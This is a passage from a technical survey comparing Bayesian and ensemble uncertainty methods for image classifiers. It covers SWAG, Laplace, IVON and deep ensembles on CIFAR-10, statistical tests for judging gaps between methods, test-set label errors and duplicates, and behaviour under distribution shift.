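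Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested all three explanations in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*. They found that any one of them alone could produce the effect, so augmentation was sufficient but not necessary. This means no single explanation covers every network and dataset. In comparisons of methods on CIFAR-10, the width of the posterior is therefore one more setting to tune. A method with a well-chosen width can beat one with the theoretically correct width, even if both use the same shape.

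### Thirty networks per setting

Jordahn and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether placing a Gaussian around each member improves an ensemble. They trained WideResNet-16-4 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, 30 times each from different starting weights. They held out 2,000 training images and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest NLL on those images.

They then fitted SWAG and last-layer Laplace to each of the 30 networks. For SWAG they tried 21 learning rates per network, and for Laplace 21 prior precisions, choosing the value with the best validation NLL each time. Finally they drew random combinations of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks, 30 combinations of each size. Every ensemble with SWAG or Laplace averaged 200 samples per image, divided equally among its members. Here are the test NLLs:

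| Network and method | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16-4, plain | 0.222 | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| WideResNet-16-4, SWA | 0.210 | 0.167 | **0.145** | **0.137** | **0.134** |
| WideResNet-16-4, last-layer Laplace | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| WideResNet-16-4, SWAG | **0.180** | **0.160** | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| WideResNet-28-10, plain | 0.215 | 0.161 | 0.134 | **0.125** | **0.120** |
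| WideResNet-28-10, SWA | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.130 |
| WideResNet-28-10, last-layer Laplace | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SWAG | **0.146** | **0.136** | **0.130** | 0.128 | 0.127 |

With a single network, SWAG is far ahead. For both architectures, plain ensembles overtake Laplace ensembles once they have five members and SWAG ensembles once they have ten. Accuracy explains almost none of these differences. With 20 WideResNet-16-4 members, plain, SWAG and Laplace ensembles all classify 95.4% of the images correctly.

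A simple curve describes the NLL of an ensemble with $K$ members. For WideResNet-16-4, the figures from two members upwards are within 0.001 of

$$\text{NLL}_{\text{plain}} \approx 0.135 + \frac{0.080}{K}, \qquad \text{NLL}_{\text{SWAG}} \approx 0.142 + \frac{0.037}{K}$$

SWAG already gets some of the benefit of averaging by sampling around one network, so it gains less than half as much from additional members. It also levels off at a higher NLL, and the two curves cross at about six members. The same calculation gives a crossing at about seven members for WideResNet-28-10. For Laplace, the crossings are at three to four members.

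In Jordahn and colleagues' average ranks, plain ensembles come first on NLL for 10 and 20 members, but those ranks also include CIFAR-100, a set of film review sentences and a set of molecules. The CIFAR-10 results alone differ slightly, with SWA ensembles beating plain ones at every size on WideResNet-16-4. Like plain ensembles, SWA ensembles use a single set of weights per member, so this result isn't evidence that the Gaussian helps.

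The standard errors for these rows are 0.001 or less. They are slightly too small for the largest ensembles, because any two sets of 20 networks drawn from the same 30 share at least ten. The gap between plain and SWAG ensembles of 20 is 0.004 on the smaller network and 0.007 on the larger one. This is strong evidence that the Gaussian doesn't help at that ensemble size, but the harm is small.

The pattern for Laplace held when Jordahn and colleagues put batch normalisation back in WideResNet-16-4. With five members, plain and Laplace ensembles both had an NLL of 0.134. With 20, plain ensembles did better, at 0.125 against 0.128. Restoring batch normalisation lowered the NLL of a single MAP network from 0.222 to 0.185, a bigger improvement than Laplace had made.

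### Why the Gaussian stops helping

One possible cause was the number of samples, since with 200 samples and 20 members, each member contributes only ten. Jordahn and colleagues increased the total and found that NLL had already stopped improving at 200. Dividing the samples equally among the members was slightly better than drawing them at random.

Unequal weights did not help either. Jordahn and colleagues fitted the weights to the validation images, which should favour any members that are much better than the others, but the fitted weights were almost equal. On a scale where 1 means exactly equal, they scored 0.99997 on CIFAR-10, which for an ensemble of 20 corresponds to weights that typically differ from the average by around 1%.

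Jordahn and colleagues shrank the Gaussians by multiplying every covariance by a number $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1. For a Gaussian, this is the same as setting the posterior temperature to $\lambda$, so the experiment also tests for a cold posterior. In nearly every case, some value below 1 improved NLL. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width could beat both the plain ensemble and the full-width one ($\lambda = 1$), most clearly with five and ten members. These results come from the test set, so the best $\lambda$ would do slightly worse if it were chosen on validation data.

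This fits the earlier result that an ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each SWAG model to give good probabilities on its own. For WideResNet-16-4, the ECE rose from 0.009 for a single SWAG model to 0.018 for an ensemble of 20, whereas ensembling the plain network lowered its ECE from 0.032 to 0.009. A single SWAG model is 94.1% accurate, so with an ECE of 0.009 its mean confidence can be at most 95.0%. Averaging raised accuracy to 95.4% but doesn't raise mean confidence, so the SWAG ensemble is underconfident.

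Calibration could account for roughly half of the final 0.004 gap in NLL between SWAG and plain ensembles. If an ensemble is 95.4% accurate and has the same confidence on every image, being underconfident by 1.8 points adds 0.003 to its NLL, and being underconfident by 0.9 points adds 0.001. NLL after temperature scaling would settle the matter, but Jordahn and colleagues do not report it. They suggest tuning the members jointly in future, and also mention the crude approximations and the prior as possible causes.

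The SWA solution at the centre of SWAG matters here too. On WideResNet-16-4, an ensemble of 20 SWA networks has an NLL of 0.134 and the corresponding SWAG ensemble has 0.143, so sampling made the predictions worse. On WideResNet-28-10, SWAG has a slightly lower NLL than SWA (0.127 against 0.130), but the plain ensemble does better than both.

### IVON, dropout and a trap with Laplace

IVON changes how a network is trained, so Jordahn and colleagues reported it in an appendix rather than in their main comparison. They used the settings Shen and colleagues recommend for ResNets. On WideResNet-16-4, a single IVON model had an accuracy of 94.0% and an NLL of 0.179, as good as SWAG's and much better than the MAP network's 0.222. Its ECE of 0.007 was the lowest of any single model.

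On WideResNet-28-10, the same method did worse than MAP, with an accuracy of 92.7% against 94.7% and an NLL of 0.225 against 0.215. Doubling the training from 200 to 400 epochs made no significant difference. Jordahn and colleagues think more tuning would help, but it takes a lot of computation because each new setting requires training from scratch. The results support the suspicion that poor settings hurt IVON in the comparison by Fadel and colleagues, and they show that IVON's recommended settings do not transfer reliably between two networks of the same family. Ensembles of IVON models followed the usual pattern on the smaller network, where 20 members reached an NLL of 0.145, against 0.139 for plain networks.

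Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during both training and prediction, did well for such a simple method. A single WideResNet-28-10 with dropout had an NLL of 0.153, close to SWAG's 0.146. Dropout ensembles of this network had the lowest NLL at five members, 0.128. They tied with plain ensembles at ten members and had a higher NLL at 20, 0.124 compared with 0.120.

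The Laplace experiments also showed that it is easy to tune the prior precision for one way of turning the Gaussian over logits into probabilities and then mistakenly predict with another. When Jordahn and colleagues tuned it for sampling but predicted with the probit formula, the NLL of a single WideResNet-16-4 rose from 0.208 to 0.358, far worse than with no Laplace approximation, and its ECE rose to 0.146. Using the probit formula for both tuning and prediction gave an NLL of 0.201. One likely reason is that the formula uses each logit's variance separately. If all the logits move up and down together, the softmax probabilities don't change, but the formula still lowers the confidence.

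### Comparing methods at equal cost

An ensemble of 20 networks costs 20 times as much as one, so it ought to win. A fairer question is which method gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of training, storage or prediction time. Daxberger and colleagues measured the storage of a WideResNet-16-4 at 11 megabytes, and Jordahn and colleagues trained the same architecture for 100 epochs, so it is possible to put their figures together:

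| Method | Training epochs | Passes per image | Storage | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 100 | 1 | 11 MB | 0.222 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 100, plus a pass over the data | 1 | 37 MB | 0.208 |
| SWA | 200 | 1 | 11 MB | 0.210 |
| SWAG | 200 | 200 | 1,100 MB | 0.180 |
| Two plain networks | 200 | 2 | 22 MB | 0.175 |
| Five plain networks | 500 | 5 | 55 MB | 0.151 |
| Five SWA networks | 1,000 | 5 | 55 MB | 0.145 |
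| Ten plain networks | 1,000 | 10 | 110 MB | 0.143 |

(The Laplace figure includes a full Hessian for the last layer's roughly 2,570 weights. The Kronecker version needs only 12 megabytes in total.)

Two plain networks have a lower NLL than one SWAG model after the same amount of training, and they need a fiftieth of the storage and two forward passes instead of 200. SWAG could use fewer than 200 passes, but two would be too few. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues needed about three samples just to match the NLL of the SWA network, which takes one pass, and about 30 for accuracy to level off.

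SWAG looks better on WideResNet-28-10. There it added only 25 epochs to the 200 of ordinary training and reached an NLL of 0.146, about the same as three plain networks, which would take 600 epochs to train. SWAG is a reasonable choice for such a network if training takes a lot of compute and prediction can be slow. But these figures exclude the search for a learning rate. Trying 21 rates for 25 epochs each takes 525 epochs, more than two and a half ordinary training runs. For the smaller network, the search took 2,100 epochs, enough to train 21 plain networks. Someone who needs several SWAG models could search once and reuse the result.

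SWA, last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling are the options when prediction must take a single pass. SWA and Laplace have almost the same NLL on the smaller network, but SWA doubles the training time and raises accuracy from 93.8% to 94.2%. Jordahn and colleagues recommend considering last-layer Laplace when there isn't enough storage for several networks, and plain ensembles otherwise.

Unlike SWAG's rivals in the table, snapshot ensembles save training time by storing and running more networks. Ashukha and colleagues found that methods that save several networks from one run usually needed two to five times fewer epochs than deep ensembles for the same performance, but up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots at 40 epochs each take 4,000 epochs and perform as well as a deep ensemble of 32.6 networks, which would take about 9,800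 epochs. Each prediction needs 100 passes instead of about 33. The saving in training time depended heavily on the learning rate schedule and could disappear with poor settings.

A better recipe for ordinary training can help more than any of these choices. Maddox and colleagues trained one WideResNet-28-10 in the ordinary way and got an NLL of 0.129 and an accuracy of 96.4%. Jordahn and colleagues needed more than five networks of the same nominal architecture to reach that NLL, and even 20 together were only 96.1% accurate. Their recipe used a different normalisation, fewer epochs and slightly fewer training images. SWAG also lowered NLL less in the stronger network, by 0.017 compared with 0.069 in the weaker one.

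## How large must a gap be to count as evidence?

Uncertainty methods often differ by a few tenths of a percentage point in accuracy, or by a few thousandths in NLL. Chance can produce gaps of that size, because scores depend on which images are in the test set and on the random seed used to train the network. Statistics can estimate both effects, but it can't correct an unfair comparison, such as one in which researchers tuned one method more thoroughly than the other.

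### Accuracy on a limited number of images

Suppose a network would classify a share $p$ of all possible images correctly. Its accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen ones differs from $p$ by chance, and the typical size of the difference is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.10 percentage points at 99% accuracy and 0.30 points at 90%. On SVHN's 26,032 test images, it is 0.12 points at 96%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a network that scores 90.0% on CIFAR-10 could have a true accuracy between 89.4% and 90.6%.

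Researchers almost always compare two networks on the same test images. An unusually hard set of images lowers both scores, so much of the chance variation cancels in the difference, and a paired test accounts for this. If each network had its own test set, the gap between two accuracies of 99% would have a standard error of 0.14 points, and any gap below 0.28 points could easily be chance.

### McNemar's test

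Here is an invented result for two networks on the MNIST test set:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,860 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 40 |

A's accuracy is 99.2% and B's is 99.0%, a gap of 0.2 points or 20 images. McNemar's test ignores the 9,900 images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, since these don't favour either one. If the networks were equally good, each of the other 100 images would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b = 60$ images in A's favour and $c = 40$ in B's, the test statistic is

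$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{100}} = 2.0$$

The chance of a split at least this uneven is about 4.6% by the bell-curve approximation and 5.7% by an exact coin-toss calculation, so a gap of 20 images is borderline evidence here. If the split were 30 to 10, the probability would be 0.2%, and the same gap would be strong evidence. If the networks never made the same mistake, the split would be 100 to 80, and the probability would be 16%.

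Papers rarely report how often two networks disagree, but a rule of thumb helps. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. The gap then has to be about twice the square root of the number of mistakes:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected disagreements | Gap needed |
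|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 100 | 0.20 points |
| SVHN | 96% | 1,040 | 0.24 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1,000 | 0.62 points |

(These gaps are slightly too large, because the disagreements include images that both networks get wrong in different ways.)

On MNIST, Toure and Stephens's rank-1 network classified six more images correctly than Bayes by Backprop. By this standard, that gap does not count as evidence. A gap of six would pass the test only if rank-1 also got right every image that Bayes by Backprop got right, which is unlikely when each network made about 180 mistakes.

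The rule does not apply to methods that start from the same trained network. Last-layer Laplace changes very few of its MAP network's predictions, so a small gap can be significant. If ten predictions went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 3.9% of the time.

### A paired bootstrap for NLL

NLL is an average of penalties, so there are no wins to count. Instead, take the difference between the two networks' penalties, $-\ln p(\text{true})$, on each image. The average difference is the gap in NLL, and a paired bootstrap estimates how much it depends on which images happen to be in the test set:

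1. Draw $n$ images at random from the $n$ test images, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the differences over the images drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

A few confident mistakes can decide the result. Suppose network A's penalty is 0.002 lower than B's on 9,995 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. On the other five, A gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 and B gives it 0.30, so A's penalty is 8.0 higher. The difference in NLL is

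$$0.0005 \times 8.0 - 0.9995 \times 0.002 = 0.002$$

B has the lower NLL on the test set, although A did better on all but five images. A has the lower NLL in every bootstrap sample that draws those five images at most twice in total, which is about one sample in eight. The 95% interval runs from A being 0.001 better to A being 0.006 worse, so we can't tell from this test set which network has the lower NLL in general.

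The bootstrap resamples only the mistakes already in the test set. If a network makes one disastrous mistake per 10,000 images on average, a test set of that size has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the interval will be far too narrow. The Brier score is less vulnerable because no single image can add more than 2.

### What three training runs can show

McNemar's test and the bootstrap compare two particular networks. Researchers usually want to compare two methods, and training each one again might reverse the result. They therefore repeat the training and report a mean followed by a ± figure, which can stand for different quantities.

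The *standard deviation* $s$ measures how much single runs vary, and more runs don't make it systematically smaller. The *standard error* $s/\sqrt{k}$ describes how far the mean of $k$ runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many. Fadel and colleagues give the standard deviation over three runs, while Jordahn and colleagues give two standard errors over 30 networks or ensembles. The NeurIPS conference asks authors in its checklist to state which of the two they use.

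A 95% interval for the true mean is

$$\bar x \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With many runs, $t$ is close to the familiar 1.96, but with three it is 4.30. It is so large because three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. For bell-curve data, the estimate can easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 times the true value. The interval is therefore $4.30/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.5$ standard deviations either side of the mean. Extra runs narrow it quickly:

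| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.37 |

(NumPy, a widely used Python library, by default divides by $k$ instead of $k-1$ when it calculates a standard deviation. For three runs, the multiplier for such a figure is 3.0.)

On CIFAR-10, the NLL of Fadel and colleagues is 0.407 ± 0.010 for VIKING and 0.406 ± 0.005 for last-layer Laplace. With three runs each, the difference of 0.001 has a standard error of

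$$\sqrt{\frac{0.010^2}{3} + \frac{0.005^2}{3}} = 0.0065$$

For these two standard deviations, a standard formula for samples with unequal variances gives a multiplier of about 3.2. The resulting 95% interval runs from VIKING being 0.020 better to 0.022 worse, so these runs do not show which method is better.

The same calculation shows how well VIKING's improvements over MAP stand up:

| Dataset | Gain in accuracy (points) | Reduction in NLL |
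|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.015 ± 0.010 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 0.078 ± 0.023 |
| SVHN | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.024 ± 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3 ± 2.7 | 0.129 ± 0.131 |

Here the ± figures are 95% intervals. All four gains in accuracy are larger than chance would easily explain, but only two of the reductions in NLL are. The measured reduction on CIFAR-10 is very large, but its interval just includes zero because NLL varied so much across the three MAP runs. More runs would probably confirm the reduction, but they would not show whether the MAP networks had a fair training recipe.

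### How much the random seed matters

To measure variation between seeds, Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. At 64 epochs, the longest training length, mean accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

Jordan tested whether some seeds produce better networks by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their seeds had done well only on particular images.

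The explanation is that a network's mistakes on different images are almost independent from run to run. One test image, for example, was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes are independent, both should be right in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. With independent mistakes, the variance of test accuracy is

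$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From this small difference, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind would vary between runs by only 0.033 points.

The amount of variation also follows from calibration. In a two-class problem, suppose a share $q$ of all training runs would assign an image to the first class. If these shares are calibrated, the image belongs to that class with probability $q$. A random run is then wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the variance across runs of whether the image is classified correctly is half that, $q(1-q)$. Over a test set of $n$ images, the variance of accuracy is therefore about the error rate divided by $2n$. Jordan tested this on 511 two-class problems made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted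 the variation between runs almost perfectly. The formula isn't exact for ten classes, but for a network with 5.58% error it gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, close to the 0.15 that Jordan measured.

In 2024, Jordan repeated the measurement with the fast CIFAR-10 recipe, using 10,000 runs for each of several settings. In each setting, the variance of true accuracy was at most a fifth of the variance of test accuracy. This surprised Jordan because the runs lasted at most 20 epochs, and similarly short runs in the earlier study had varied much more in true accuracy. Jordan concluded that this variation depends more on how quickly training converges than on the number of epochs. True accuracy can still vary substantially when fine-tuning is unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large on a small dataset, it varied by about two points between runs.

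We can use these findings to check the small networks of Fadel and colleagues. If runs differ only by independent mistakes, the standard deviation of their accuracy can't be larger than the ordinary standard error, which is about 0.4 points for a network with 82% to 84% accuracy on 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, their MAP runs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and their IVON runs 1.7. Even with only three runs, chance is very unlikely to explain this, so the networks must have differed in real quality. Jordan found the same in runs stopped after four epochs, which had a standard deviation of 0.56 points when independent mistakes alone would give 0.22. This strengthens the suspicion that the MAP and IVON networks had not finished training. The last-layer Laplace networks from the other study varied by only 0.1 points.

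Jordan studied accuracy, not NLL. One run could be slightly more overconfident than another on every image, and that difference would not average out over the test set.

### Other sources of variation

Most papers change only the seed between runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured what else affects a score on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 with a VGG11 network. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 times, varying only that source.

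The choice of images for training and testing produced the most variance. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training images. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods, trying up to 200 settings per search. On average, this still produced as much variance as the starting weights. The average improvement in published results on these tasks was only about twice the standard deviation of a single result.

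Running more seeds doesn't remove the variation from sources that stay fixed. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one score and $\rho$ the correlation between scores that share the same fixed choices, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As $k$ grows, this variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With $\rho = 0.5$, for example, a thousand runs are about as informative as two independent repetitions of the whole experiment. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights, 100 runs were at most about as informative as two repetitions. When they also changed the data split, the image order and every other source of variation except the settings, 100 runs were as informative as 2 to 100 repetitions, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for repeating the search for settings every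 time.

They also simulated how often different rules lead to the wrong conclusion. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. They recommend estimating how often method A beats method B when both use the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds. A counts as better if the 95% interval for this probability starts above 0.5 and ends above 0.75. This rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real improvements. If scores follow a bell curve, a probability of 0.75 means the methods' average scores differ by about one standard deviation of the scores across runs.

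Detecting such an advantage reliably takes 29 runs of each method. With three pairs of runs, A would win all three 12.5% of the time even if the methods were equally good. Winning every pair is significant at the usual 5% level only with six or more pairs.

### Tuning, selection and bold type

More runs won't correct a comparison that favours one method. For example, the search for VIKING's settings covered 72 combinations, while IVON's covered 12.

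If researchers choose settings by their test scores, a wider search can also benefit more from luck. Suppose all settings are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 points. On average, the best of 12 will then score about 0.24 points above the true value, and the best of 72 about 0.36. Researchers can even choose the seed this way. Jordan found seeds with test accuracy above 95%, more than half a point over the mean, but choosing one of them would bring almost no benefit on new images. Choosing settings on separate validation images removes this bias from the test score, but the wider search still has an advantage.

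A table that bolds only the best mean can make a tie look like a win. In the appendix of the VIKING paper, last-layer Laplace's NLL of 0.406 on CIFAR-10 is in bold and VIKING's 0.407 is not. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method whose difference from the best could be due to chance. By the two-sample interval above, VIKING, SWAG and, narrowly, MAP would also be in bold, even though MAP's NLL is 0.536. Comparing many methods also produces some false winners, so a large table should use a stricter significance threshold.

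### Wrong labels

Even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy on mislabeled images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such images in ten datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not Fashion-MNIST or SVHN. An algorithm flagged images whose label disagreed with a trained network's predictions, and five people then reviewed each one. An image counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with its label. The reviewers confirmed 15 errors among the 10,000 MNIST test images and 54 in the CIFAR-10 test set. These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the unflagged images.

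Fifteen images are 0.15 points of accuracy on MNIST, which is more than the gap between many methods. The effect on NLL can be larger still. If a network gives each wrong label a probability of 0.00001, the 15 images add 0.017 to its NLL. A less confident network that gives them 0.01 adds only 0.007. That 0.010 difference is almost as large as IVON's lead over VIKING on MNIST (0.043 against 0.055). There is no evidence that wrong labels caused that lead, but rescoring both methods without these images would be an easy way to check.

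Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of the 13 CIFAR-10 networks that Northcutt and colleagues tested, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone was very different. Networks that agreed most with the wrong labels tended to do worst on the corrected ones, and the small VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19. They calculate that VGG-11 would beat VGG-19 overall if the share of such images rose by 5%. But the reviewers agreed on a new label for only 18 CIFAR-10 images, which is too few to rank 13 networks. The evidence for the reversal is stronger on ImageNet, which has 1,428 corrected images.

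### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found a different flaw in CIFAR-10. They used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 286 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, such as the same photograph with shifted colours, and another 39 had one within the test set. A ResNet-110 made no mistakes on those 286 images, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set.

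ciFAIR-10 replaces the duplicates in CIFAR-10's test set with new images from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. This raised the error rates of six architectures by an average of 0.41 percentage points. Memorisation probably accounts for less than half of the rise, because the new images must have been harder than average. The ResNet-110 made 51 more mistakes after about 325 images were replaced, so it got at least 16% of the new ones wrong. It would have made only about 18 mistakes on them if they had been as hard as the rest of the test set.

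Only a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet swapped places in the ranking. They differed by one image on the original test set and by five on the new one.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Researchers have compared models on the same CIFAR-10 test images for many years and kept the designs that scored well, so some of the apparent progress could come from fitting those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested this by building a new test set of about 2,000 images. They drew the images from the same source, matched the mix of subtypes in each class (including the unusually high share of stealth bombers among the airplanes) and followed the original labelling instructions. They collected all the images before running any classifier on them.

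All 30 models did worse on the new images. A typical ResNet fell from 93% to 85%, and the best model from 97.1% to 93.0%. But the models kept nearly the same order, and a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.62\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 65.5$$

On average, a one-point lead on the old test set became a lead of about 1.6 points on the new one. If years of reuse had produced models that suited only the old images, those leads would have shrunk. Recht and colleagues conclude that overfitting to the test set probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy, and that even small differences in how people select images can lower accuracy by several points.

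MNIST allows a similar check. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), MNIST's original test set was as large as its training set, but a smaller set of 10,000 became standard. Researchers later identified the 50,000 unused digits. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) retested classifiers on these digits and found that the ranking was again broadly the same. Using 50,000 images also reduces the gap needed to separate two networks. At 99% accuracy, the rule of thumb gives a gap of about 0.09 points, down from 0.20.

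Wrong labels, duplicates and years of reuse have therefore changed accuracy scores much more than they have changed rankings. This supports relying on large gaps, but gives less support for relying on the small ones between uncertainty methods. The 30 models of Recht and colleagues ranged from about 80% to 97% accuracy on the old test set, and many of the gaps were far larger than chance could produce. The top five were within about 0.2 points of each other on the old images and moved by up to three places on the new ones. Those moves could be due to chance, because the new test set has 2,000 images and the 95% intervals at their level of accuracy extend more than a point on each side. These studies also ranked models only by accuracy, so they don't show whether rankings by NLL or calibration would be as stable.

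### What a convincing comparison reports

- The score of the trained network that each method started from, or of a MAP network with the same recipe and training time.
- The score of every run, the number of runs, what varied between them, and whether ± means a standard deviation or a standard error. Ten runs are much better than three.
- A 95% interval for the difference between methods, based on shared seeds and data splits where possible.
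- The range and number of settings tried for each method, the images used to choose them, and whether the best setting was at the edge of the range.
- NLL before and after temperature scaling, along with accuracy and mean confidence. An ECE also needs its binning rule and the value that chance alone would give.
- Bold type for every method that the data can't separate from the best.
- The predicted probabilities for every test image, so that others can run paired tests and rescore the methods without mislabelled or duplicate images. Jordahn and colleagues went further and released their trained networks.

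## Do the rankings hold on shifted data and larger models?

Networks in use receive images unlike the ones they trained on, such as out-of-focus photographs or, for a digit classifier, a picture of a shoe. Rankings from ordinary test images hold only partly in these cases. Deep ensembles have mostly kept their lead on altered images, but they have gained little when every member starts from the same pretrained language model. Some of the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images have very poor NLL on ordinary ones.

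Accuracy, NLL and ECE still apply to altered images, such as a rotated 4 or a truck in fog, because each image has a correct label. An unfamiliar image belongs to none of the classes, so any class the network predicts is wrong, and the best it can do is assign the image high uncertainty.

### Calibration on altered images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared methods under *distribution shift*, where the test data differ systematically from the training data. They rotated and translated MNIST digits, and tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five severity levels. The methods included single networks with and without temperature scaling, dropout, deep ensembles and variational inference, all trained on clean data.

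Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. Good calibration on clean images usually didn't predict good calibration on altered ones. For example, suppose temperature scaling lowers a network's mean confidence on clean images from 95% to 90%, which matches its accuracy. If fog then cuts accuracy to 60% but confidence only to 80%, the network is overconfident by 20 points, and no test on the clean images could have detected this. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but did clearly worse than ensembles as the shift increased.

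*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) sums up the ranking as deep ensembles first and variational inference last. However, Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though hard to get working on ImageNet and on text. They also found that the methods' ranking on MNIST was a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets.

*Bayes without Underfitting* repeats this kind of test with rotated MNIST, rotated Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 images altered by fog or blur. It reports that the projected posterior stays accurate as the shift grows and that the loss-projected posterior keeps a low, stable ECE. The accuracy result is usable, but the ECE result is doubtful because all the paper's ECEs for the unaltered datasets are impossible.

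### Why accurate sampling can do worse

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most faithful of the posterior samplers, beat ensembles on clean CIFAR-10 images, but it can do much worse than a single network on corrupted ones. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report 44% accuracy for HMC on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for a single MAP network.

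The reason is easiest to see on MNIST. Some pixels near the corners are black (value 0) in every training image. A unit in the first layer computes a sum $\sum_j w_j x_j$, so the weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the training loss. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the weight to zero, but an accurate sampler draws it at random from the prior.

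Now suppose that noise raises 100 of these pixels to 0.5. In the MAP network the sum doesn't change. In a network sampled from the posterior, it changes by a random amount with variance

$$\sum_j x_j^2 \,\alpha^{-1} = 100 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. Every first-layer unit receives its own random push of about 0.5, and the later layers then work from scrambled features. Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't repair this, since each of them is reading a badly distorted image.

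The same thing happens whenever the training images satisfy a fixed linear relation that the corruption breaks. If two pixels are always equal in training, only the sum of their weights matters, and the posterior does not constrain the difference. A deep ensemble largely avoids the problem because its members are all MAP networks. Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior, which gives little variance to directions in which the training images hardly vary.

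This is a difficulty for VIKING and the projected posterior, which by design put variance into directions that the training data do not constrain, including the weights on dead pixels. The resulting disagreement should help flag strange images, but it could also make predictions worse on images that are merely noisy. Fog and blur, the corruptions in *Bayes without Underfitting*, may be a mild test of this, because random noise breaks far more of the regularities in the training images than they do.

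Seligmann and colleagues measured how far each method's predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 were from HMC's. Ensembles of IVON or SWAG models came closest, and even single SWAG and IVON models were closer than a deep ensemble. But if HMC predicts badly on corrupted images, being close to it is no advantage.

### Shifts that occur naturally

Seligmann and colleagues mainly used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. Their tasks included recognising animals in photographs from new camera locations, classifying land use in satellite images from different years, and identifying genetic treatments from images of cells in new laboratory batches. Two more used text. For all five of these tasks, they fine-tuned pretrained networks instead of training from scratch.

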